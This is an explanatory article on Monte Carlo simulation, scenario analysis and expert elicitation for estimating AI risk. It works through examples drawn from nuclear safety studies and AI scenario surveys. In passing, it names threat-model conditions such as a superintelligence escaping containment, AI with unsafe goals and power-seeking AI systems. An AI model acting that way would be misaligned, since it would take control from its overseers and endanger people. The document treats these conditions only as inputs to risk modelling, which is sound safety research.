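# Monte Carlo simulation for exploring combinations of AI risk conditions and rare extreme scenarios

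## What Monte Carlo simulation is and why it is used on AI risk

Monte Carlo simulation is a way of calculating with uncertain quantities. For each one, the analyst specifies the possible values and how likely they are. A computer then picks a value for every quantity at random, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Counting the results shows how often each kind of outcome occurs, including rare and very bad ones. Engineers have long used the method on nuclear plants, and financial analysts use it on investments. Researchers now apply it to the risks of advanced AI, such as criminal attacks carried out with an AI system's help or the loss of human control over such a system. Several such simulations appeared in 2025 and 2026.

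### A worked example

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate how much damage AI-assisted break-ins at power companies do in an average year. She breaks this into the number of serious attempts per year, the share that succeed, and the cost of each success. Her best guesses (invented for this example) are 100 attempts, 1% and $10 million, which multiply to a loss of $10 million a year.

She isn't sure of any of these guesses, though. She is 90% confident that there are between 20 and 500 attempts, that between 0.2% and 5% of them succeed, and that a success costs between 1 million and 100 million dollars. So she replaces each guess with an input distribution, a probability distribution that represents her beliefs about that input by giving the probability that it falls in any given range. She chooses lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows the bell curve. They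 suit quantities that can't be negative and that people misjudge by a factor ("five times more or less") rather than by a fixed amount.

Now the computer draws. One random draw of all the inputs, together with the outcome that follows from it, is a run. Four runs might look like this:

| Run | Attempts | Share that succeed | Cost of a success (million dollars) | Yearly loss (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
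| 1 | 60 | 2% | 4 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 210 | 0.5% | 30 | 31.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.4% | 12 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 130 | 3% | 85 | 331.5 |

After 10,000 runs, the analyst sorts the losses from smallest to largest. The median, the value with half of the runs below it, is about 10 million dollars, the same as the best-guess answer. The mean is about 69 million. The 5th percentile, the value with 5% of the runs below it, is about 0.4 million, and the 95th is about 255 million. The loss exceeds 1 billion dollars in about 1 run in 100, so the exceedance probability for a billion (the probability that harm is greater than that level) is about 1%.

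Those rare, extreme values are the tail of the distribution, and they account for most of the expected damage in this example. The worst 5% of runs produce about 63% of total losses, and the worst 1% produce about 36%. The best-guess answer is fine as a figure that is as likely to be too high as too low, but the average loss is seven times as large.

It might seem that the analyst could skip the simulation and multiply her three high values instead. That gives 500 × 5% × 100 million, or 2.5 billion dollars, which is nearly ten times the true 95th percentile. Only about 1 run in 400 reaches it, because three independent draws seldom come out high together. (If the three quantities rose and fell in step, 2.5 billion would be the right figure, so the assumption of independence matters a great deal.)

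This particular example doesn't actually need a computer. The product of independent lognormal quantities is itself lognormal, and the figures above come from the formula:

$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{\sigma^2/2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = 0.98^2 + 0.98^2 + 1.40^2 \approx 3.9$$

Here 0.98, 0.98 and 1.40 are the standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) of the logarithms of the three inputs. A simulation would give results close to the formula's, though the mean would vary by about 7% between sets of 10,000 runs because a few enormous losses largely determine it. Simulation becomes necessary when the rule for combining the inputs has branches and thresholds, for example "if a company detects the intruder within a day, the cost falls by nine tenths, unless a second attack is under way". Such rules usually have no formula for the result, but a computer can still apply them 10,000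 times.

### Chance and ignorance

Suppose the analyst knew that there are exactly 100 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success. The number of successes would still vary from year to year. About 37% of years would have none, 37% would have one, and 26% would have two or more. This is chance variation, and no amount of research can remove it. But the analyst doesn't know whether the success rate is 1% or 5%, because it depends on existing attackers and defences that the analyst knows too little about. Uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty, and better evidence can reduce it.

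This distinction affects how to read a result. The simulation above drew only from epistemic uncertainty, because its outcome was the average yearly loss. When 1% of its runs exceed a billion dollars, the analyst gives a 1% probability that the *average* yearly loss is above a billion dollars, which is different from expecting one billion-dollar year per century. An analyst can draw from both kinds of uncertainty in one simulation, first drawing a success rate and then a number of successes given that rate, but readers can easily misread the results if the report doesn't say so.

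Uncertainty about AI risk is mainly epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, attribute it to the lack of historical data, outside researchers' poor access to the models, and the way developers make them. Developers fit billions of parameters to data and have no blueprint of the resulting model comparable to an engineer's design for a valve, where the purpose of each part is known.

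### From neutrons to reactors

The mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann developed the modern Monte Carlo method in the late 1940s, in the American nuclear weapons programme at Los Alamos. They wanted to know how neutrons travel through fissile material. The equations were too hard to solve directly, so they used an early computer to simulate many random neutron paths and counted the outcomes. The method is named after the Monte Carlo casino.

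Nuclear safety analysts later faced a problem that AI risk analysts now have, which is estimating the probability of something that has not happened. A team under the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen took on this problem in the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over from its predecessor. About 50 commercial plants were running in the United States, and none had had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen planned to use more powerful computers, fault trees and a growing body of operating data to estimate the probability of a major accident from the failures of individual components.

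In a fault tree, the analyst starts from the disaster and works backwards, through AND and OR gates, to the combinations of failures that would cause it. In an event tree, the analyst starts from one initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and works forwards, adding a fork for whether each safety system works or fails. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the 1975 study was the first large-scale use of both.

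Every gate and fork needs a probability, and the analyst is unsure of those probabilities too. In each run, the computer randomly draws a probability for every basic failure from that failure's input distribution and passes the values up the tree. At an AND gate, it multiplies them if the failures are independent. At an OR gate, it takes one minus the probability that none of the failures occurs. Each run produces one probability of disaster at the top of the tree, and many runs produce a distribution of these probabilities. A later NRC reactor study, NUREG-1150, used a similar method, with expert panels supplying distributions for important questions about the physics of an accident.

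The 1975 study by Rasmussen's team put a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, for 100 plants, and allowed for an error of a factor of five either way on the accident probabilities. Critics thought this far too confident. According to the regulator's own historian in NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), an outside committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and faulted the executive summary for neglecting the uncertainty. The Commission accepted the committee's findings. Two months later, a small loss of coolant and operator mistakes both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. The study had identified both as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Its estimate of the overall risk held up less well than its account of how accidents could happen, even though the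 industry had real data on pumps and valves.

### An early model for AI

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, brought the fault tree to AI. Their subject was a superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In their account people first build a "seed AI" able to improve itself. It then improves itself again and again (the "takeoff"), gains a decisive advantage over humanity, and uses it to cause a global catastrophe. Near the top of the tree stand six conditions, all of which must hold:

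- a takeoff to superintelligence is possible at all
- someone builds a seed AI
- containment fails
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail
- the AI does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals

Barrett and Baum also included decisions that could change the odds, such as having boards review risky research. They treated each condition as either true or false and did not assign probabilities. They considered many of the values highly uncertain and thought that rigorous estimates would take far more research than one paper could include, but they wanted someone to do that work carefully.

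The probability of catastrophe depends heavily on the probabilities assigned to the six conditions. If each condition has a 50% chance, given that the ones before it hold, the probability of catastrophe is 1.6%. At 80% each it is 26%, and at 90% it is 53%. Reasonable people could defend any of these, so the tree alone does almost nothing to establish how large the risk is.

The structure was also partly uncertain. Barrett and Baum listed four kinds of safety measure that developers might build into a seed AI, but could not tell whether one working measure would be enough or all four would be necessary, so they marked the gate "AND/OR?". If each measure has a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that safety fails is 0.8% if one working measure is enough and 76% if all four are necessary. They suggested assigning a probability to each version of the gate. In a simulation,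 that would mean drawing the gate at random in each run along with the numbers. The results would then reflect the uncertainty about the gate, though someone would still have to estimate how likely each version is.

### Why AI risk attracts the method

The simplest reason to use Monte Carlo simulation on AI risk is that no AI catastrophe of the kind Barrett and Baum described has happened, so its probability can't be estimated from past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents. Touzet and colleagues recommend expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists, and say Monte Carlo simulation can compensate for scarce data. This slightly overstates what simulation can do, because random draws add no information about the world. They carry the experts' uncertainty through to the result, whereas a single best guess would hide it, but the result is only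 as good as the experts' judgements.

Monte Carlo simulation is also useful because many conditions could matter in combination. Fast technical progress may be manageable under strong international rules but dangerous during an arms race. Ten conditions that can each hold or not make 1,024 combinations, and twenty make over a million, too many for anyone to think through one at a time. A computer can sample them and pick out those that lead to severe harm.

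Some researchers doubt that the older nuclear tools are adequate for AI risk. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, think that fault trees and event trees alone may be too simple for AI catastrophes, which involve interacting technical, economic, political and social factors. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, add that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which is reasonable for a reactor but much less so for a general-purpose AI system deployed in the world. Monte Carlo simulation doesn't solve this problem, because it can draw only from conditions that someone thought to include.

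Regulation is a more practical reason to use Monte Carlo simulation. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic" risks, including help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signatories commit to modelling each such risk with "at least state-of-the-art" methods and estimating how probable and how severe the harm is. The Code's glossary defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", but it names no method. Jackson and colleagues' objection that the Code leaves the term undefined is therefore not strictly right, but it holds in substance.

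The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* does not require simulation either. A signatory may express its estimate as a probability distribution, a verbal score such as "moderate", or a cell in a table, such as one that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact. Whichever form it chooses, it must describe the results of its risk modelling to the EU's AI Office before it puts the model on the market. The underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce them.

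## How scenario methods choose combinations of conditions, and what they leave out

Planners were combining uncertain conditions to describe possible futures decades before anyone did so for AI. They begin with dimensions, which are uncertain aspects of the future such as the speed of AI progress. Each dimension has a few possible conditions, such as "slow" and "fast", and a scenario is a combination of conditions with at most one from each dimension. There are soon too many combinations to consider one by one, so planners need a way to choose among them.

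### The two-by-two matrix

The simplest scenario method uses only two dimensions with two conditions each. A planner who picks the speed of AI progress (slow or fast) and the strength of international governance (weak or strong) gets a grid with four cells. She writes a short story about the world in each cell, then checks how a proposed policy would fare in all four. According to The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios*, governments and large companies still use this method, and it suits trends 10 to 20 years out.

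*Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, uses a somewhat larger grid. It crosses three timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as humans across the board, with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe. Crossing them is useful because conditions can interact. Judged on timing alone, AGI in 20 years may look better than AGI in 5, because there is more time to prepare. But if safety turns out to be easy, a planner might prefer to have AGI and its benefits sooner.

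Convergence Analysis estimates that people can reason through combinations by hand for at most about four to six dimensions. It cites Hua and Belfield, who studied how well EU competition law would hold up under different paths of AI development. Their dimensions produced 486 combinations, which was too many to work through, so they mostly assessed the law against one dimension at a time and left out how the dimensions interact.

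### General morphological analysis

General morphological analysis, which the astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed at the California Institute of Technology, is used for larger problems. The planner makes a table with a column for each dimension and lists that dimension's conditions in it. Each scenario combines one condition from every column.

Many of these scenarios make no sense, so the next step is cross-consistency assessment. The planner checks each pair of conditions and strikes out the pairs that could not hold in the same world. Striking out a pair removes every full combination that contains it, so this takes much less work than checking every combination. Ten dimensions with three conditions each make 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs, and each pair struck out removes up to 6,561 combinations.

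Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, gives three grounds for striking out a pair of conditions: they contradict each other logically, they are highly improbable together in practice, or the planner rejects the pair on normative grounds, which Ritchey says to use with care and label clearly. He reports that this assessment can shrink a typical table by 90% or even 99%. Removing logical contradictions excludes no possible scenario, but removing improbable pairs is a problem for anyone looking for rare and extreme cases, because surprising combinations are the most likely to look implausible to the people assessing them.

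Between August 2024 and April 2025, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, built a set of AI scenarios for policymakers. It started with 25 dimensions and kept nine, each either true or false, which gives 512 combinations. It worked through pairs and triplets, discarding combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten typical scenarios. The four exclusions it describes would alone cut the 512 combinations to 210.

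One of the four rules concerns three dimensions. A "clear front-runner" means that one developer is at least a year ahead of all others. A "narrow" American lead means that the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. CFG judged that these could not both be true without an international agreement to coordinate AI development. That is right if the front-runner is American. But the literal definitions also fit a future in which a Chinese developer is at least a year ahead of all others, so the rule excludes that future too.

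CFG also dropped the combination of powerful open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and no large-scale misuse, because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy, not because it considered the combination unlikely. It excluded some other possibilities before it began combining conditions. For example, it left a sudden jump to superintelligence out of its nine dimensions because it saw this mainly as something that raises the chance of misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't share its developer's goals. Respondents to an earlier survey had rated this kind of jump as the most harmful condition.

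### The Kilian, Ventura and Bailey study

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey published that survey in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022, revised 2023). They applied general morphological analysis to 14 dimensions of AI's future. Six concern the technology, such as its capability and the speed of the transition. Three concern competition between countries and companies, and which kinds of risk dominate. The other five concern control, including technical safety and governance.

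The text gives the number of conditions as 47, but the table of results has only 46. Four dimensions have four conditions and ten have three. The number of full combinations agrees with the table:

$$4^4 \times 3^{10} = 256 \times 59{,}049 = 15{,}116{,}544$$

To score the conditions, Kilian and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, risk analysts and members of online AI safety forums. They received 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact, and suspect that fewer people answered the impact questions because these called for more speculation. *AI Alternative Futures*, the public call for participants, asked people to rank impact from the greatest benefit for stability and safety to the greatest downside risk. A high impact rating therefore means "bad", not an estimate of deaths or dollars. The organiser conceded in the comments that the survey was "rather ambiguous".

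Respondents judged each condition by itself. Kilian and colleagues then averaged the answers, which gives ratings like these on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | Condition | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition | Slow | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| | Moderate, uncontrolled | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| | Moderate, competitive | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| | Fast takeoff | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Race dynamics | Cooperation | 0.13 | 0.37 |
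| | Isolation | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| | Monopolization | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| | Arms race | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| International governance | Weak | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| | Moderate | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| | Strong | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Region that gets there first | US or EU | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| | Asia-Pacific | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| | Other | 0.53 | 0.27 |

"Fast takeoff" here means reaching superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. AI systems that seek influence and resources for themselves had the next highest impact rating (0.84), after fast takeoff and an arms race. The likelihood ratings are not probabilities. The ratings for the four race dynamics conditions add up to 2.16, but because those conditions exclude each other, their probabilities could add up to at most 1.

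The ratings also reflect opinion in 2022. Respondents thought high-level AI was more likely to arrive in 20 to 40 years (0.66) than in under 20 (0.42). In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that prediction markets and models based on computing power now put AGI in the 2030s.

Next, Kilian and colleagues combined the conditions in pairs by averaging their ratings. For example, AGI has an impact of 0.74 and a likelihood of 0.51, and a competitive transition has 0.50 and 0.55, so the pair has an impact of 0.62 and a likelihood of 0.53. They also calculated correlations between the conditions. After removing redundant and inconsistent pairs, they had 1,120 left.

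This number is puzzling because 46 conditions form only 981 pairs across different dimensions, and even 47 conditions form only 1,081 pairs of any kind. Most likely, the data included three extra conditions. The appendix defines three "superintelligence scenarios", such as many narrow AI systems merging into one superintelligence, and similar entries appear in the network analysis. Treating them as a fifteenth dimension gives 1,119 pairs. If so, the assessment removed almost nothing except pairs from the same dimension, and it kept pairs like "low capability" with "fast takeoff", even though "low capability" means that AI barely improves. Convergence Analysis praises the study for distinguishing plausible combinations from implausible ones, but the count suggests that the study ruled out very few.

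Finally, Kilian and colleagues sorted the pairs with k-means clustering. The analyst chooses the number of groups, and the computer places that many centres among the data points. It then assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. Kilian and colleagues settled on four groups, matched each condition to the group where it scored highest, and wrote a story for each group.

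| Future | Transition | Who has the technology | Race dynamics | Region | Arrival of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Slow | Widely available | Isolation | US or EU | After about 2062 |
| Accelerating Change | Moderate, competitive | Leading companies in several countries | Monopolization | West | 2042 to 2062 |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Unexpected, spread across networks of AI agents | Leading companies in several countries | Monopolization | West | 2042 to 2062 |
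| Emergence | Fast takeoff | One company or government programme | Arms race | Asia | Before 2042 |

Kilian and colleagues rated Emergence as somewhat unlikely but with very high impact, and the other three as less severe.

They did not use Monte Carlo simulation. They did not draw random futures or calculate a distribution of outcomes. They used one average impact and one average likelihood for each condition, and left disagreement between respondents out of the pair scores.

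### Would simulation find what these methods miss?

Kilian later proposed simulation himself, in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024), a paper about structural risks. These risks arise from the way AI changes trust, power and incentives in a society, rather than from a single accident or attacker. He suggests tracking these changes with an index and using its values to set up simulations, which can reveal "counterintuitive dynamics that other methods may miss".

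Kilian mentions Monte Carlo simulation in a single sentence, as one of three options. He then develops a different one, agent-based modelling, in which the analyst gives simulated companies, governments and criminals rules of behaviour and observes what happens over hundreds or thousands of runs. For low-probability risks, he recommends wargaming. He ran no simulations, so the paper makes a case for trying Monte Carlo simulation but offers no evidence that it works.

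*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) argues more directly for Monte Carlo simulation, which can show when an AI system that usually brings gains also risks rare but extreme failures.

Older scenario methods may miss extreme cases because averaging pulls scores towards the middle. The 2022 study is a good test of this because its ratings are public. A fast takeoff (0.88) under ideal corporate safety standards (0.12) gets an impact of 0.50, as does a moderate, uncontrolled takeoff (0.60) with widely available AI (0.40). They get the same score even though the first might be a disaster that good standards narrowly prevent and the second a long period of disruption.

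More seriously, an average is never higher than the larger of its two numbers. No respondent rated a fast takeoff and an arms race together, and averaging their separate scores gives 0.87, slightly less than a fast takeoff alone. If the two make each other much worse, as many people who worry about AI believe, the method can't show it.

Averaging the likelihoods of two conditions is wrong because, on any scale of likelihood, a combination can't be likelier than either of its conditions. Fast takeoff has a likelihood of 0.45 and an arms race has 0.67, so the average of 0.56 makes a fast takeoff with an arms race likelier than a fast takeoff overall. This error makes combinations of an unlikely condition with a likely one look more common than they should.

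Clustering averages the scores again. With 1,120 pairs in four groups, each centre is the average of about 280 pairs, so it can't lie at the edge of the data.

The study still produced an extreme scenario, Emergence, which has the condition with the highest impact rating in at least nine of the 14 dimensions: AGI, a fast takeoff, centralised control, the current AI paradigm, a sudden gain from existing computing power, arrival within 20 years, an arms race, power-seeking AI and a start in Asia. Kilian and colleagues matched conditions to groups by their scores, which put the worst conditions together and so kept the worst case.

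Reducing the 15.1 million combinations to four futures loses the variety of bad cases. Nearly 3.8 million of the combinations include a fast takeoff, but Emergence is the only one of the four futures that does. Emergence takes place in Asia and the other three take place in the West, so none of the four has a fast takeoff in the United States or Europe, even though respondents thought advanced AI was most likely to appear there. Somebody using the four futures to prepare for a fast takeoff would prepare only for one in Asia.

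Random sampling would find that case easily. If a computer drew each condition with equal probability, about 1 run in 12 would have a fast takeoff in the US or EU. Even a combination as specific as a fast takeoff with an arms race and weak international governance would occur in about 208 of 10,000 runs, and the analyst could see how those runs differed in their other conditions.

Sampling also leaves out most combinations. Ten thousand runs cover at most 0.07% of the 15.1 million, and the chance that they include a particular one is about 1 in 1,500. Sampling can show how common a kind of outcome is, given the inputs, but it is bad at finding a single case that nobody is looking for. A computer could check every combination in this table, so random draws aren't necessary here. They become useful when the ratings are uncertain or the table is much larger.

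The rule for scoring a combination also limits what a simulation can discover. If a scenario's impact is the average of its conditions' ratings, the worst scenario is the one with the highest-rated condition from every dimension, and finding it takes no simulation. A simulation can find an unexpected disaster only if the rule lets conditions make each other worse. Somebody has to write that rule, and the surveys contain no information about it. I think this is the main weakness in the claim that simulation finds what scenario methods miss.

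Scenario planners can use cross-impact analysis to account for how conditions affect each other's likelihood. Experts estimate how likely each event is by itself and how likely it is if each of the other events happens. According to Koessler and Schuett, organisations then usually run Monte Carlo simulations to check that the estimates are consistent. A related method, which *Polyscene* (2026) compares with morphological analysis, scores every combination by how its conditions promote or inhibit each other and keeps only the consistent ones.

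### The case for a few good stories

Many scenario planners would say they never aimed to cover millions of combinations. Sarma and colleagues, in a report drafted largely by language models and directed and checked by researchers, compare AGI to a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001. Defence planners prepare for such events without first agreeing on their probability. They pick scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for, and work out a response. Sarma and colleagues add that plans for a demanding scenario are often useful in easier ones. They also point out that an official can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular policy would change that probability.

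*The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) describes a single story that taught people a lot. In the 2001 Dark Winter exercise, participants responded to a fictional smallpox attack on the United States. The exercise exposed a shortage of spare hospital capacity and conflicts between state and federal authorities. Those weaknesses were real whatever the probability of a smallpox attack, and a table of 10,000 simulated attacks would probably have shown them to officials less effectively.

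Planners can also choose extreme cases on purpose. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) describes building a central scenario from the most common condition in each dimension and then adding outliers as stress tests. Similarly, anyone who noticed that the 2022 study had no fast takeoff in the West could write a fifth future to fill the gap. Adding cases this way addresses the complaint that small sets leave out extremes, but only for extremes that somebody has noticed.

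A hand-picked set of dramatic scenarios can distort planning as badly as a set of comfortable ones. Montgomery and Nelson cite Nancy Kanwisher's finding that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which was a very unlikely way for a war to start. Kanwisher argues that such scenarios encouraged the military to keep nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made an accidental war more likely.

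Detailed stories also seem more likely than they are. In what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy, people judge a story with more events to be more probable, although each added event can only make it less probable. If each of the 14 conditions in a scenario had an 80% chance and they were independent, the whole scenario would have about a 4% chance. Montgomery and Nelson warn that officials tend to anchor on one scenario even when they have several, and that frightening scenarios lead people to ignore probability altogether.

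Plausibility is also an unreliable standard. In 2020, Montgomery and Nelson advised planners to avoid heroic assumptions about technology, such as the assumption that humanity would soon reach the "singularity", a point of runaway technological change. In 2026, Sarma and colleagues want government agencies to prepare for AGI arriving within a few years. A planner who followed the 2020 advice would have discarded scenarios that the 2026 report treats as urgent.

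Montgomery and Nelson suggest using stories together with computer models, so that planners explore many more scenarios and still have a few that people can discuss. That seems right, because stories and models are useful for different decisions. A government can rehearse its response to a fast takeoff without knowing how likely one is. But to decide how much money to move from pandemic preparedness to AI, it needs at least a rough idea of the likelihood, which four stories can't provide.

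## Turning expert judgement into probability distributions

A simulation of AI risk needs a probability for every condition and a distribution for every uncertain quantity, and most of these have to come from experts. The modellers must decide what to ask the experts, which curve to fit to their answers and how to combine conflicting answers. Any of these decisions can change the final risk estimate severalfold.

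### What to ask experts for

| The expert gives | Example | What a simulation can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A rating | "Fast takeoff: 2 out of 5 for likelihood" | Nothing, until someone converts the rating into a probability |
| A probability | "A 15% chance of a fast takeoff by 2040" | Make the condition hold in about 15% of runs |
| Percentiles | "5% sure the loss is below $20 million, 50% sure it is below $200 million, 95% sure it is below $5 billion" | Draw a loss in each run from a curve that fits the three numbers |
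| A full distribution | "Out of 100 points, 30 on minor harm, 50 on substantial harm, 20 on severe harm" | Draw a level of harm in proportion to the points |

How the interviewer handles a question also matters, especially for extreme events. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) describes an unpublished study in which David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. The experts disputed that this could ever happen. Manheim pointed out that other natural events could be catastrophic, asked for a fundamental reason why a disease couldn't be, and had them think through what properties such a disease would need. All but one then gave useful answers that agreed reasonably well. If he had recorded their first response, the probability would have been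 zero, and a condition with zero probability never occurs in a simulation run.

### From ratings to probabilities

An analyst has to convert likelihood ratings, like those in the 2022 survey by Kilian and colleagues, into probabilities before using them in a simulation. The survey's four conditions for AI capability received average ratings of 0.27, 0.62, 0.66 and 0.51 (the last for AGI). These add up to 2.06, whereas probabilities would add up to 1.

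The obvious remedy is to divide each rating by 2.06. This assumes that a condition with twice the rating is twice as probable, which nobody asked the respondents. Perhaps they bunched their answers towards the middle of the scale, in which case squaring the ratings first would undo some of the bunching. Or perhaps they seldom marked anything below 0.25, even things they thought practically impossible, in which case the analyst should subtract 0.25 first. The results, rounded, are:

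| Method | Rated 0.27 | Rated 0.62 | Rated 0.66 | Rated 0.51 (AGI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the total | 13% | 30% | 32% | 25% |
| Square, then divide | 6% | 33% | 38% | 23% |
| Subtract 0.25, then divide | 2% | 35% | 39% | 25% |

The probability of AGI is about the same under each method, but the probability of the least likely condition ranges from 2% to 13%. This is a problem for studying rare scenarios, because they depend on unlikely conditions, whose probabilities change most with the method.

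Dividing by the total also discards information about how likely respondents thought the conditions were overall. Someone who rates all four conditions 0.2 ends up with 25% for each, as does someone who rates them all 0.9. In the same survey, fast takeoff's rating of 0.45, out of a total of 1.88 for its dimension, becomes a 24% chance. Respondents who put their mark a little below the middle of the scale may not have meant a probability that low.

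An analyst who has only ratings can run the simulation with several ways of converting the ratings to probabilities and check whether the conclusions hold. Going back to the experts and asking them to split 100% between the four conditions would be better.

### Fitting a distribution

When the uncertain quantity is itself a probability, analysts usually choose the Beta distribution, which never goes below 0 or above 1. Its two parameters, *a* and *b*, work like counts of imaginary past successes and failures, and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Beta(2, 18) has a mean of 10% and a 90% range from about 2% to 23%. Beta(20, 180) has the same mean but a narrower 90% range, from about 7% to 14%, which suits an expert with much more evidence.

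For a single yes-or-no event, the width of this range doesn't change how often the event occurs. It happens in about 1,000 of 10,000 runs whether the analyst enters a fixed 10% or draws the probability from either curve. The width matters when one unknown probability applies to many events. Suppose 20 attacks share the same success rate. If the rate is exactly 10%, six or more attacks succeed in 1.1% of runs. If the computer draws the rate from Beta(2, 18) once per run, six or more succeed in 5.3% of runs, because in some runs the rate is high for all 20.

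For a quantity with firm limits, analysts often ask for a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. The triangular distribution joins these with straight lines. The PERT distribution, which project planners developed, is a smooth curve through the same limits that puts more weight on the most likely value. Take the lead of the foremost AI developer over its nearest rival, with a minimum of 0 months, a most likely value of 6 and a maximum of 36:

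$$\text{triangular mean} = \frac{0+6+36}{3} = 14, \qquad \text{PERT mean} = \frac{0 + 4\times 6 + 36}{6} = 10$$

The triangular curve gives a 13% chance of a lead longer than two years, and the PERT curve about 2%.

Neither curve produces a lead of more than 36 months, so the expert must take "maximum" literally. Interviewers often use vaguer words. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) asked experts for the lowest plausible, highest plausible and best estimate of each price change, and told them that the best estimate need not lie in the middle. If an expert takes "highest plausible" to mean the 95th percentile and the analyst enters it as a maximum, the simulation omits the worst 5% of outcomes the expert had in mind.

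Losses usually call for the lognormal distribution. Suppose an expert on AI-assisted cyberattacks gives the three percentiles in the table above: $20 million, $200 million and $5 billion. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above its middle, and the 5th percentile lies the same distance below. Fitting the two outer answers (in millions of dollars) therefore gives:

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(5000/20)}{2 \times 1.645} \approx 1.68, \qquad \text{median} = \sqrt{20 \times 5000} \approx 316$$

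But the expert put the median at 200 million. A lognormal curve has only two parameters, so it generally can't match three percentiles. To match these three, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median would have to equal the ratio of the median to the 5th percentile, but the first is 25 and the second is 10. The analyst could instead match the median and the 95th percentile, which gives σ ≈ 1.96 and lowers the 5th percentile from 20 million to 8 million.

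The mean loss is about $1.3 billion with the first curve and $1.4 billion with the second, but the chance of losing more than $50 billion rises from 1 in 780 to 1 in 420. The expert gave no answers beyond the 95th percentile, so the extreme tail depends on the analyst's choice of curve. A careful interviewer therefore reads such figures back to the expert and asks which is closer to what they believe.

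### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance and another gives it 20%. Their average is 10.05%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The analyst turns each probability into odds (the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), multiplies the two odds, takes the square root and turns the result back into a probability:

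$$\sqrt{\frac{0.001}{0.999} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8}} \approx 0.0158, \qquad p = \frac{0.0158}{1.0158} \approx 1.6\%$$

In 10,000 runs, the catastrophe occurs about 1,005 times with the average of the experts' probabilities and 156 times with the geometric mean of their odds. The ratio between the two results grows when the worried expert is outnumbered. With nine experts at 0.1% and one at 20%, the average is 2.1% and the geometric mean of odds gives 0.17%.

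The average makes sense if one expert understands the situation, the other doesn't, and the analyst can't tell which. The geometric mean makes more sense if both have read the evidence with some random error, and their estimates are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Unlike the average, it also has the advantage of giving the same answer whether the analyst combines the estimates before or after both experts correctly update on the same new fact.

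The geometric mean of odds has the weakness of being sensitive to tiny probabilities that nobody can judge. If the calm expert says 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, it falls from 1.6% to 0.05%, while the average stays at 10%. If the calm expert says 0%, it is 0% whatever the other expert thinks. The average therefore looks like the better default when searching for severe cases, because one confident optimist can't remove a danger from the simulation. The analyst should still report both results when they differ this much.

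Similar choices arise when experts give whole distributions. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that losses will be between $1 million and $10 million, and another is 90% sure that they will be between $1 billion and $10 billion. Averaging the distributions produces two humps, one for each expert's view. Averaging the percentiles produces a single range from about $0.5 billion to $5 billion, which leaves almost no chance of the small losses that the first expert expected. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested this on 530 experts' answers about 580 quantities with known values. Averaging the experts' distributions and then taking the median improved predictions by 46% compared with averaging their medians.

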